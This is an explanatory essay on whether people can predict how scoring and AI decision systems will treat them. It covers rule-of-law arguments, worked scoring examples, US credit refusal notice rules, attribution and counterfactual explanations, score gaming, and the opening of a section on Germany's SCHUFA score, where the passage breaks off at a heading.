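# Can People Predict How AI Decision Systems Will Treat Them?

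## What predictability means and why people are thought to be owed it

Banks, employers, online platforms and government agencies increasingly use software that scores, ranks or sorts people to help make decisions about them. Some of this software applies rules that officials or managers wrote. Some uses machine learning, in which a computer searches records of past cases for patterns that go with an outcome, such as an unpaid loan, and applies those patterns to new people. The organisation (the decision-maker) uses the output to decide who gets credit, a job interview, a benefit payment, a visa or an audience for a post. The people it decides about (the affected persons) did not build the system and do not run it, and most will never see it.

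Most of the argument about AI decision systems has concerned error and discrimination. Predictability is a separate question, and one older than computers. It is how well an affected person can tell beforehand what outcome a given behaviour will bring. As a requirement, it means that the person should be able to learn which behaviour brings an adverse outcome early enough to avoid it. A student who learns at graduation that employers filter for summer internships has learned it too late.

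An accurate and fair decision system is not necessarily predictable. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) supposes an algorithm that is reliable, unbiased and trusted, and whose results people can check against a second system. A rejected job applicant still does not know whether to find better references or take another degree. A predictable system can also be inaccurate and unfair. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) describe a coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. A runner who knows the rule can buy the right shoes, even though the rule is neither an accurate nor a fair way to choose a team.

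Predictability is easily confused with after-the-fact explanation, meaning the reasons a person receives once an adverse decision has been made. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn that a right to such an explanation will often come too late for the person who invokes it. They add that few ordinary people ever used the older European right to request the data an organisation holds on them. Explanation and predictability do overlap, since the reason for one refusal tells a person what to expect if she applies again and the rule has not changed. An explanation can also come before any decision. As Vaassen points out, a future applicant can sensibly ask which factors would decide the outcome if she applied, and somebody who understands the system can answer.

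### What a person can know, step by step

Predictability comes in degrees, and an invented example shows them best. A car-sharing company scores everyone who wants to join:

$$\text{score} = 50 - 10F + M + A$$

Here *F* is the number of speeding fines in the last three years, *M* is the age of the applicant's phone number in months (capped at 24), and *A* is 15 for applicants aged 25 or over and 0 for younger ones. The company admits anyone with 60 points. The phone number's age is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for a quality the decision-maker cares about, in this case reliability.

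Ana is 22, has one recent fine and got her phone number six months ago. Her score is 50 − 10 + 6 + 0 = 46, and the company turns her down. What she could have done about it depends on how much she knew.

| What Ana knows | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| That a score exists | Ask about it, or look for a company without one. She may also tidy up her bank account for nothing. |
| The factors | Forget the bank account. She is about to switch phone company and cannot tell whether a new number would help or hurt. |
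| Their direction | Keep the old number and slow down. |
| Their weight | See that one fine costs her as much as ten months with the same number will earn. |
| The threshold | Work out that she is 14 points short and will qualify in 14 months if she collects no more fines. |
| How long the rule will last | Decide whether those 14 months are worth waiting. |

People often overlook the last row. Suppose the company re-estimates its formula on fresh data every year, and the next version gives half a point per month instead of one. Even a two-year-old number then earns only 12 points, which leaves Ana at 52. Her plan fails although everything she learned was true when she learned it. Barocas and colleagues, drawing on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, count this as a harm to autonomy in its own right, because people cannot plan their lives around decision rules that keep changing.

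Real systems are often harder to predict than Ana's formula, in which each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount. In many machine-learned models, a factor has no single weight, and whether it helps or hurts can depend on the values of the others. An old phone number might help a young applicant but make no difference for a middle-aged one. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh borrows Creel's distinction between knowing the broad rules that connect inputs to outputs, knowing the code, and knowing how the program handled a particular case. Ana needs to know the broad rules. Where a model is too complex to have rules people can understand, engineers can build a simpler model that imitates it and does have such rules. The imitation will sometimes be wrong, and Vredenburgh takes seriously the worry that it may give people only an illusion of understanding.

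A person can also know exactly how a system works and still be unable to change its decision. Ben is 22 like Ana, has two fines, and has kept the same number for years. He scores 50 − 20 + 24 + 0 = 54. Even if he knows the formula, nothing he can do will get him accepted before one of the fines lapses or he turns 25. A thirty-year-old with the same record scores 69. If the company went by age alone, Ben could predict exactly when it would accept him but could do nothing to change the date.

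Barocas and colleagues use the word recourse for a person's capacity to change a decision by changing something about themselves, and they point out that it can fail in less obvious ways than age. Only some credit applicants can afford to move to a neighbourhood that the lender's model scores more highly. Some factors record other people's acts or misfortune, so many US states limit how far car insurers may use events such as the death of a spouse or child. Predictability without recourse is still useful, because Ben can stop applying and buy a bicycle, but it does not meet the requirement that people can avoid the bad outcome.

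### The argument from the rule of law

The rule of law is usually understood to require that people be able to know the rules they live under. In *The Morality of Law*, first published in 1964, Fuller tells the story of a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Five of them bear on predictability: Rex can keep the rules from the people they bind, write them so that nobody understands them, change them so often that people cannot plan around them, require what nobody can do, or announce one rule while his officials enforce another. The other three are having no general rules at all, making rules retroactive, and making rules that contradict each other. Fuller argues that a system that fails badly enough in any one of these ways is not a legal system.

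Hayek argues in *The Road to Serfdom* that government should be bound by rules "fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can foresee with fair certainty how it will use its coercive powers and plan their own affairs accordingly. He concedes that no state fully achieves this, since legislators and officials are fallible. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz derives much the same list of requirements as Fuller from the idea that law is there to guide conduct. It cannot do so unless people can find out what it is and act on it. Raz says bluntly that wicked laws can pass this test. US courts apply a related idea when they strike down statutes too vague for ordinary people to follow.

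Now take the car-sharing company, and suppose it is entirely open. It can still fail on all five counts.

Suppose the company publishes its whole model. If the model is Ana's three-term formula, she can read it. If it is a neural network, she downloads a file of several million numbers and learns nothing about how to behave. The staff cannot explain the rule to her, because the training process produced it and nobody at the company wrote it. Publishing a neural network therefore achieves neither publicity nor clarity. Constancy fails with each retraining, and it can fail without retraining too. If the company admits the hundred best applicants each month, the threshold depends on who else applies. Possibility of compliance fails wherever age or bereavement carries weight.

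Congruence is the subtlest of the five. The company announces that it turns away careless drivers, but it enforces a rule about fines and phone numbers. The two will agree for most applicants, or the score would be useless, but they won't agree for everyone. Barocas and colleagues, following the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, describe a highly skilled driver who pays a high insurance premium for owning a bright red sports car. The generalisation about red sports cars is statistically sound but false of this driver. They also cite an automated assessment of who should receive a state-provided caregiver, in which the assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee.

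When an important outcome depends on what Ana does, she needs to be able to foresee it as much as she would if she were under orders. A sceptic could object that this stretches the texts, since Fuller and Hayek wrote about orders backed by force, and the company has only made a forecast about Ana, not ordered her to keep her phone number. That difference is real, and it means nobody can accuse her of disobedience, but it doesn't remove the reason for requiring predictability.

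The absence of commands may make things worse. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues that publicity is an "accidental virtue" of law, a moral benefit that exists because law could not work without it. States cannot watch everyone, so they rely on people to comply voluntarily, and people cannot comply with laws they have never heard of. Insurance used to have a similar virtue. When nobody could predict who would be unlucky, the lucky had to subsidise the rest. Once prediction improves, that fairness disappears unless somebody deliberately restores it.

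Software can do without this cooperation. Meta, which owns Facebook, built a boundary into its Horizons virtual world that makes it impossible for users to grope one another's avatars, instead of forbidding them to do so. The boundary works equally well on people who do not know it is there. Lazar's extreme case is Pre-Emptopolis, an imaginary online society whose designers have removed every option they dislike and so never need to announce a rule. Penalties can also work without being announced, where monitoring is cheap and sanctions are automatic. Lazar is writing about systems that stand between people, such as platforms and search engines, and leaves aside tools that merely inform an official's judgment, for instance on bail. But his reasoning mostly applies to scoring too. A lender that only wants to sort good risks from bad does not need applicants to know how it sorts them, so they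 will get advance notice only if somebody wants them to have it and pays for it.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh argues for a similar demand without starting from law. One case behind the argument is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs because of it could find no one to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone who couldn't explain a measure could justify judging people by it.

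On this argument, a right is a constraint on what decision-makers may do. A constraint counts as a right only if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes burdens that everyone concerned could accept. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which combines several abilities. People want to have some say in what the rules are, to hold decision-makers to account for past mistakes and unfairness, and to use the rules to pursue their own goals over time, as when somebody spends years qualifying for a post. Predictability serves this last, forward-looking ability, which also depends on being able to hold decision-makers to account, because planning for years makes sense only for a person who can expect to get errors corrected along the way.

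To contest a decision, people need the reasons that are supposed to justify the rule behind it. If they want to steer decisions by changing what they do, they need the rule itself and general causal knowledge of what people have to do to satisfy it. For example, a borrower who hears only that debt counts against her may spend a year improving a debt ratio that the lender doesn't use.

Vredenburgh concedes that tailoring an explanation to each person would cost too much, and instead proposes general descriptions of the rules plus free expert help in using them, as caseworkers once provided. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call about a missing signature. What the right requires also depends on what is at stake. If a system imposes serious harms or withholds entitlements, the right forbids procedures that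 people have no chance of learning to comply with. If it allocates benefits that people compete for, it may be enough that all competitors are equally well informed.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject this conclusion in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that explanations sometimes serve important functions but that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or misdirected. This objection is weaker against predictability than against individual explanations, because predictability only requires the decision-maker to state a general rule once, in advance. A society could require that for welfare, credit and employment without holding that every automated decision gives someone a personal claim to reasons.

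### Rules computed for one person

Some legal scholars think computers could give far better notice than law ever has. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predict "micro-directives", commands that software would compute for one person in one situation. They imagine a citizen who is "informed of exactly how to comply with every relevant law before she acts". Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, call the device that would deliver these commands a legal satnav.

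Drink-driving shows the appeal of automated instructions tailored to each person. A single blood-alcohol limit is clear, but it lets some impaired people drive and stops others who are fine. A law against driving while "unduly dangerous" would fit its purpose exactly, but whether a driver had broken it would depend on the judgment of the police officer who stopped them. A system that monitored how each person drove could instruct them to stop when their driving became dangerous. That rule would be precise, fit its purpose and be known to the driver.

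Endicott and Yeung accept that use but object to making it the general way of governing, even granting, for argument's sake, that the technology works. They say the state must treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves, and must act through officials who can answer for what they do with reasons. A program might correctly infer from a dead woman's online life whom she would have wanted to have her house, but she would have done nothing to give it, and nobody could thank her for it. Similarly, a model trained on earlier rulings might predict almost perfectly whether a court would find that an Uber driver is an employee, but if the prediction simply became the ruling, nobody would have weighed the driver's arguments. On their view, better guidance cannot make up for these losses.

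This argument is compatible with the claim about better notice, since its point is that other things matter too. But the notice is also flawed, because it covers only the present. A legal satnav could tell Ana each morning whether the car-sharing company would take her that day, but not whether it would take her next spring, when she needs the car. Hayek's citizen can plan because the rules stay the same. A general rule also lets people learn from each other, since what happened to a neighbour is evidence about what will happen to them. Individually computed rules remove that evidence, and Lazar remarks that once a system tailors its governance to each person, it is unclear what treating people consistently would even mean.

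### Whether private firms owe it too

The arguments of Fuller, Hayek and Raz all concern states. A firm can turn a customer away but cannot imprison them, and the customer can go to another firm. The law often reflects this difference. In the United States, as Barocas and colleagues explain, government decisions must have a rational basis, partly because people cannot switch to another government, while companies are often free to decide for poor reasons or none. In theory, companies that do so will lose out to competitors.

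Vredenburgh asks whether an institution is hierarchical and whether people can realistically avoid it, rather than whether it is public or private. People can easily do without a loyalty card, but not without credit or wages, and a firm that controls access to such things has power over their prospects much like a public authority's. Applying to a different firm may not help. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. Lazar goes further and holds that platforms govern in the full sense, because they set and enforce the norms under which their users deal with one another.

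*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several legal duties that private firms already have or soon will. US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. European data protection law gives people rights against fully automated decisions with serious effects, and Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from January 1, 2027. Most of these duties begin only after a decision has been made, so they are stronger evidence that firms can bear such burdens than that the law already requires advance notice.

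The reply to the objection still allows that some firms owe people less predictability than a state does. By Vredenburgh's own test, one employer among hundreds owes less than a welfare office, and where lenders use many different scoring models, knowing how any one of them works matters less. A private firm owes more when people have fewer alternatives to it, and it owes the most when all the alternatives buy the same score.

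### Gaming, genuine improvement and correcting errors

Advance notice is useful because people can act on it, which is also what worries decision-makers. Ana, still at 46 points, has three quite different ways to raise her score.

If she takes over her brother's phone contract, with a number he has had for six years, her score jumps to 64 but her driving doesn't change. This is called gaming, which means changing a proxy to get a better decision without improving the quality it stands for. Barocas and colleagues give the familiar example of teaching to the test, where drilling raises the mark without improving the underlying ability.

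She can drive more slowly and avoid new fines until the old one lapses. She would then really be a better candidate, which the company should welcome.

Or she can check the register and find that the fine belongs to another woman with the same name. Having it removed doesn't change her driving or anything else about her, but it makes her score more accurate and harms no one.

The first two differ in whether the factor helps cause the outcome the decision-maker cares about, not in the person's intentions. Barocas and colleagues mention job seekers who spend money in good faith on credentials that help them get hired but teach them nothing about the work. Most machine-learned models only find factors that correlate with the outcome, so Vredenburgh suggests telling people about causes, so that they develop the qualities and not the proxies. This works for Ana's fines but not for her phone number.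 "Drive carefully" is advice she cannot game, but it would not have told her why a careful driver with a new number gets turned down. "Keep your number" would have told her, but it also invites her to call her brother. How often people respond to disclosure by gaming is an empirical question.

Correcting errors raises no such conflict, but automation can make it harder. Barocas and colleagues observe that an applicant could once tell a loan officer that the file was wrong. An online form may have no field for this. Even if it does, Ana has little reason to check her file for a stranger's speeding fine unless she knows that fines count.

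## Credit refusals in the United States: reasons after the decision

American lenders must tell a refused applicant more than the car-sharing company tells Ana. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since 1976. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, writes and interprets. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also applies when a lender has relied on a credit report, the file that a credit bureau compiles on a person's debts and payments.

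The resulting letter is called an adverse action notice. A lender must send one when it turns down an application, closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to give applicants the reasons so that they could improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. Helping applicants improve their credit comes close to what predictability requires, but they get this help only after a refusal.

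### What the letter has to contain

The lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. It can include the reasons or inform the applicant of the right to ask for them. If it does not include them, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has another 30 to answer, under rules that the Federal Reserve Board (2011) restated when it last revised the sample forms. The lender must give the principal reasons, and they must be specific. Writing that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of "internal standards" is not enough.

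The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, does not require a specific number of reasons but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender used a credit score, the FCRA requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of their effect. A fifth is allowed if one of the factors is the number of recent credit checks. The lender cannot give the bureau's key factors in place of its own reasons, because it may have refused credit for a different reason. The FCRA duty also applies to landlords, insurers and employers who use consumer reports, and job applicants have begun to invoke it to challenge hiring software.

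What the lender can leave out matters more for predictability. Under the commentary, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. An applicant could easily guess that direction, but not the direction for "age of automobile", another of the commentary's examples. Of the things Ana could know about her score, the letter gives a refused borrower some of the factors. It need not include their direction or weight, the threshold, how long the rule will last, or what to do next.

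FICO, whose scores most large US lenders use, gives borrowers some general information by publishing rough weights for five categories: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. Germany's SCHUFA now publishes the points that make up its score, but FICO does not. FICO's weights describe borrowers in general, and it warns that they can differ for someone with a short credit history.

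A borrower can also ask a lender beforehand for prequalification, which the commentary describes as a lender looking at someone's details and replying with the loan amounts and rates that person could get. This gives the borrower advance notice, but lenders don't have to offer it. If a lender evaluates the details and says no, it has refused an application and must send the letter.

### Drawing reasons from a points score

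Carla, a hypothetical borrower, applies for a loan from a bank that adds up points for five factors and approves anyone who scores at least 150. She scores 135 and is refused. The bank can see how many points she received for each factor, but it still has to decide which factors count as the principal reasons for the refusal. It cannot simply choose the factors where she received the fewest points, because some factors offer fewer points to everyone, so it needs something to compare her points with.

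| Factor | Carla's record | Her points | Most anyone can get | Average, applicants just over the line | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | None | 60 | 60 | 46 | 44 |
| Share of card limit in use | 45% | 30 | 55 | 31 | 42 |
| Age of oldest account | 18 months | 10 | 55 | 34 | 30 |
| Recent credit applications | One | 25 | 30 | 20 | 22 |
| Time at address | 8 months | 10 | 30 | 21 | 19 |
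| Total | | 135 | 230 | 152 | 157 |

The commentary names two acceptable comparisons and allows any other method with substantially similar results. If the bank compares Carla with applicants who only just passed, she is 24 points short on the age of her oldest account, 11 short on time at her address and 1 short on card use. If it compares her with all applicants, she is 20 points short on account age, 12 on card use and 9 on time at her address. The bank could also compare her points with the maximum, which would leave her 45 short on account age, 25 on card use and 20 on time at her address.

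Suppose the bank compares Carla with the applicants who only just passed and lists her two large shortfalls. She reads "length of credit history" and "length of residence". Both reasons are accurate, but she can't speed up either one. The next band for time at an address starts at two years and is worth 10 more points, which would leave her at 145. The next band for account age starts at five years and is worth 25 points. That would be enough for her to pass, but she won't reach it for three and a half years.

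Using less than 30% of her card limit would earn her exactly the 15 points she needs. Her limit is $4,000 and she owes $1,800, so a payment of a little over $600 would be enough. The letter doesn't mention card use because her 30 points for it are almost normal for somebody who barely passes. If the bank had compared her with all applicants, card use would have been its second reason. That would have given her a useful hint, but she still couldn't have known that about $600 was enough.

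The ranking shows how Carla differs from other people, but she needs to know which of her own circumstances she could change, by how much, and what difference each change would make. A lender can comply fully with the regulation without telling her any of this.

### Drawing reasons from a machine-learning model

A scorecard at least has points to rank. A machine-learning model may have none, so somebody first has to work out how much each factor contributed. Engineers use attribution methods for this. A widely used one, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a team among its members:

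$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* factors, and *f(S)* is the model's output for a hypothetical applicant who has Carla's values on the factors in *S* and a reference applicant's values on the rest. The calculation starts with the reference applicant and switches the factors to Carla's values one at a time, in every possible order. A factor's contribution is the average change in the output when that factor is switched.

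Suppose the bank has trained a model that starts everyone with 100 points. It deducts 50 points if the applicant's oldest account is under five years old or they have been at their address for under two years, and the deduction is still 50 if both are true. It deducts another 20 for using 30% or more of a card limit. The pass mark is 50. Carla, with her new account, new address and 45% card use, gets 30, while a reference applicant with none of these problems gets 100.

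The attribution now divides the 70 missing points. Whichever of account age and address comes first in the order takes 50 points off her score, and the other then takes off none, so each averages 25. Card use takes off 20 in every order. Account age and address therefore tie for first in the ranking, and card use comes last.

If Carla could make her account older, her score would stay at 30 because her new address would still trigger the same deduction. The same would happen if she could extend her time at the address, because her new account would still trigger it. Changing either of these two top-ranked reasons alone gains her nothing, but changing the bottom-ranked one gets her the loan. The attribution is arithmetically correct, but it splits the blame for a shared deduction fairly, which is a different task from finding a change that would raise her score past 50.

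For a plain scorecard, attribution against the average applicant gives the same numbers as the commentary's comparison with all applicants, so it also depends on the choice of comparison group. Attribution can also add errors, because many tools only estimate the result when trying every order would take too long, and others fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one for applicants similar to the one being assessed. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that lenders who rely on such approximations must be able to check their accuracy, and that this may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

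### Telling people what would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a more direct answer in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Their example is a person refused a loan with an income of £30,000 who would have received it with £45,000. In essence, a computer looks for the smallest change to the applicant's record *x* that takes the model's output *f* to the threshold *t*:

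$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\geq t$$

The function *d* measures the size of the change. Since dollars and months have no common unit, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each factor by how much that factor typically varies among people. A good explanation should also change few factors at once. Carla's could be a single sentence saying that she would have been approved with card use under 30%. She would learn which factor had to change, in which direction and by how much, without the bank disclosing the rest of its model. Wachter and colleagues consider this limited disclosure an advantage because firms resist publishing their models.

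A bank could run the same search for somebody who is thinking of applying next year, since the mathematics doesn't require a refusal first. That person would get advance notice instead of an explanation after a refusal.

The smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval may be one that nobody can make, such as being four years older. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) therefore searches over actions a person could take. Someone first specifies which changes are possible for each factor. For example, people cannot choose to change their age, they can gain a degree but not lose one, and their card debt can go up or down. The program then looks for the easiest permitted action that produces an approval. The method is restricted to models that add up weighted factors, as a scorecard does, so a standard optimisation program can either find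 that action or prove that none exists.

A lender can use this proof before anyone applies, by taking a sample of likely applicants and counting how many of those it would refuse have no way to win approval. Ben, whom the car-sharing company turned down for his age and his fines, would be included in such a count. But the result depends on the list of permitted actions, which the lender usually writes.

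Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that the factors in a model often don't match the actions people take. Carla could lower her card use by paying $600 or by opening a second card, but the second card would add a recent credit application to her record and perhaps lose her the points she had gained. Someone who changes jobs to raise her income loses her years of service with the old employer.

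They object to the distance measure because difficulty differs from person to person. A bank can't tell from the spread of card debt in its records whether $600 is a week's spare cash for Carla or her rent. It also can't see the rest of her life, so advice that helps her get the loan can still be bad for her overall. If she empties her savings to reach 30%, she may get the loan and then have nothing left when her car breaks down.

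They also question assumptions about the model. The bank may retrain it while Carla is saving up. Doing more than recommended may not always raise the score, so an applicant who does could be refused again. A loan decision is also rarely a plain yes or no, since a bank can approve Carla at an interest rate she would never have accepted.

The lender could address this by learning what each applicant can afford and cares about, but Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan find it paradoxical that the lender would have to pry into people's lives to respect their autonomy. They add that a refusal usually has many true explanations, and whoever picks one gains some power over what the applicant does next. A bank, for example, might pick the explanation that steers the applicant toward whatever earns the bank more.

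These objections apply more strongly to personal advice presented as complete than to giving Carla the table. If she knows the points and the threshold, she can weigh $600 against her other needs without the bank knowing anything about them, and she can see that a second card would also lose her points. Publishing the table doesn't address retraining, and it wouldn't work for a model with no readable table. But much of the difficulty in choosing the right counterfactual arises because the bank keeps the rule secret and discloses only one of its consequences at a time.

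### Whether the information changes what people do

Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman tested a modest form of disclosure in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021). Sallie Mae, a large student lender, had begun to make FICO scores available on its website. The researchers randomly assigned more than 400,000 of its borrowers to receive either regular emails saying that their score was available or no such emails.

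After a year, borrowers who got the emails were about 0.7 percentage points (roughly 4%) less likely to have a payment at least 30 days late. Their average FICO score was about two-thirds of a point higher, on a scale from 300 to 850. Both differences were statistically significant. These averages include many people who got the emails but never looked at their score, so the effect on those who did look must have been larger.

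In a survey of some of the borrowers, people in the email group were less likely to overestimate their own scores. This suggests that the emails worked because some people had thought their credit was better than it was, and became more careful when they found out. Paying on time is a genuine improvement, because it is what lenders want as well as something the score rewards.

Two-thirds of a point would rarely change a lending decision, however, and the experiment leaves the central question about refusal letters open. The emails drew attention to where a borrower stood but did not set out a scoring rule, and the trial did not compare people who knew the rule with people who didn't. The case for telling Carla about the $600 rests on arithmetic, and the trial did not show how many people in her position would then pay it. It does establish that a very cheap message can improve behaviour a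 little across a large population, and that at least some of the people who miss payments do so under a false impression of how they are doing.

Information is more clearly useful when the credit record is wrong. For its 2012 report to Congress on the accuracy of credit reports, the US Federal Trade Commission had about 1,000 people check their files with expert help. One in four found an error that might affect their score. One in five got a bureau to change something, and about one in twenty had a score change by more than 25 points as a result. A refusal letter gives people a reason to check their file and tells them which bureau to start with.

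### Renting a stranger's credit history

People who know the factors can also game them, as is well documented in US credit scoring. A credit-card holder can add an authorised user, who can use the account but isn't liable for the debt. The account then usually appears in the authorised user's credit file. Regulation B has long required lenders who consider credit history to count accounts that spouses share, which helped married women whose borrowing had been recorded only in their husbands' names. Parents also add their children as authorised users to help them start a credit history.

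By the mid-2000s, brokers were selling people authorised-user status on strangers' old, well-managed accounts, a practice known as paid "piggybacking". The buyer typically never receives a card. If Carla rented a place on a twelve-year-old account, her points for account age in the original scorecard would rise from 10 to 55, and her total from 135 to 180. That 45-point gain is three times what she would get from paying down her own debt, but her likelihood of repaying would not change.

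FICO announced in 2007 that its next scoring model would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would have ended the trade in rented accounts, but it would also have erased the credit histories of many spouses and children who had not paid for access. After objections and discussions with federal regulators about the protection for spouses, FICO said in 2008 that the new model would count the accounts but reduce the benefit from those that looked rented. It has not published how the model identifies those accounts.

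So the firm kept the factor public but hid one detail of how the model uses it. Genuine authorised users can still predict roughly what the account will do for them, although a child on a parent's card cannot be sure that the model will not classify her as a broker's customer. The trade survived in some form, and in 2020 the FTC sued BoostMyScore, alleging among other things that it had exaggerated how much piggybacking would raise its customers' scores.

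*Credit Where None Is Due?* (2013), by Federal Reserve economists Brevoort, Avery and Canner, estimated the possible gains in credit scores. People with short or thin credit files stood to benefit most, much as Carla does. The existence of brokers shows that people paid for these gains. Neither the estimates nor the existence of brokers shows how many loans went bad as a result, which a lender would need to know before deciding that disclosure costs too much.

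Gaming can also be hard to distinguish from honest behaviour. A cardholder who pays her balance shortly before the bank reports it to the bureau looks less indebted, even if she spends just as much that month. People also abuse the channels for correcting errors. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million consumer complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before, and blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for misusing the system.

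### The CFPB circulars and the law at the end of 2026

After lenders began to use models that their own staff could not explain, the CFPB said in the 2022 circular that they still had to give reasons, whatever technology they used. Under the circular, a lender may not use a model if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model is no defence.

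A year later, the CFPB addressed vague reasons in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). It told lenders that they could not simply choose the closest match from the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms. If a model refused somebody because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too broad, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop.

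The shopping example had a precedent in 2008, when the FTC accused the card company CompuCredit of restricting customers' credit lines for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. With a specific notice, a customer could have connected the restriction to the night club, but only after it was imposed. Few people would think to ask their card company about this beforehand.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), because the agency was still reviewing its guidance. Circulars are policy statements that do not bind anyone outside the agency, so withdrawing one did not remove the duty to give specific principal reasons. That duty comes from the ECOA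 and Regulation B, and neither has an exception for complicated models. The ban on checking the closest listed reason when it is not the actual one comes from the regulation's appendix, so it does not depend on the 2023 circular.

The withdrawal removed a formal statement that an opaque model is no excuse. But in July 2026, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), the regulator still expected lenders to treat applicants fairly and make the required disclosures, even if a lender's model was a trade secret or had learned its rules from data.

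The CFPB changed Regulation B itself in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule left the section on adverse action notices unchanged. The rule's main cut was to disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral-looking criterion can be unlawful because it harms one group much more than others without a good business reason. The regulation now rejects that doctrine for the ECOA, so a neutral criterion is unlawful under the regulation only if a lender deliberately uses it as a stand-in for a characteristic such as race.

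This affects how applicants can use the reasons in a refusal letter. If Carla's letter lists length of residence and she suspects the factor mostly excludes recent immigrants, she can no longer use Regulation B to challenge its effects without evidence of intent. State law may still help her. Two lawsuits seek to undo the rule. One is in Washington, D.C., and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the other on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

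PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that the rights of a borrower refused over her rental history also depend on how the lender obtained it. If the record came in a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied it. An applicant is unlikely to know in advance how a lender will get her rent records, or whether they will count at all.

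Colorado will go further than federal law from January 1, 2027. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that the amended law will require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct mistakes. The state's new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Seeing all the data would help most with errors outside the credit file. A borrower can order her credit report, but she cannot dispute a wrong address history or someone else's missed rent until the bank shows her what other data the model used.

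## Germany's SCHUFA score: from secret formula to published points

Unlike Carla, who never saw the table of points behind her refusal, people in Germany can now look up a similar table before they apply for anything. On March 17, 2026, SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, launched a new score and published how many points each item in a person's record earns.

SCHUFA is a private company, founded in 1927 so that firms could pool information about their customers' payments. It holds data on about 68 million people, and about 11,000 companies can consult it, according to *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026). Banks consult it before they lend. Phone companies, energy suppliers and online shops also use it to check customers, and landlords commonly ask applicants for a SCHUFA report.

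### The old score

The previous version dated from 2016. It used about 250 data attributes, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA told people which types of data it used: past defaults, the amount of credit in use, credit activity in the last year, length of credit history, and general data such as date of birth and past addresses. It kept the weights secret, officially to prevent manipulation (Basic Thinking, 2022).

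SCHUFA also calculated six different scores, for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications, retail and mail order. Consumers who asked for their score received a "base score", a percentage meant as a general guide, which did not match any of the scores companies received. A consumer could order a copy of her data and see which scores SCHUFA had sent out in the past year, but she couldn't tell what score the next company would receive.

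In 2022 SCHUFA put a simulator online with seven steps that covered 1,800 combinations of answers. It gave people a rough idea of how the main factors worked, but the formula stayed secret and rumours spread about it. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, mentions a suspicion that even divorces and the make of a person's car might count. Anyone who believed that was making the same mistake as Ana, who tidied up her bank account for nothing.

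### Twelve criteria and one person's points

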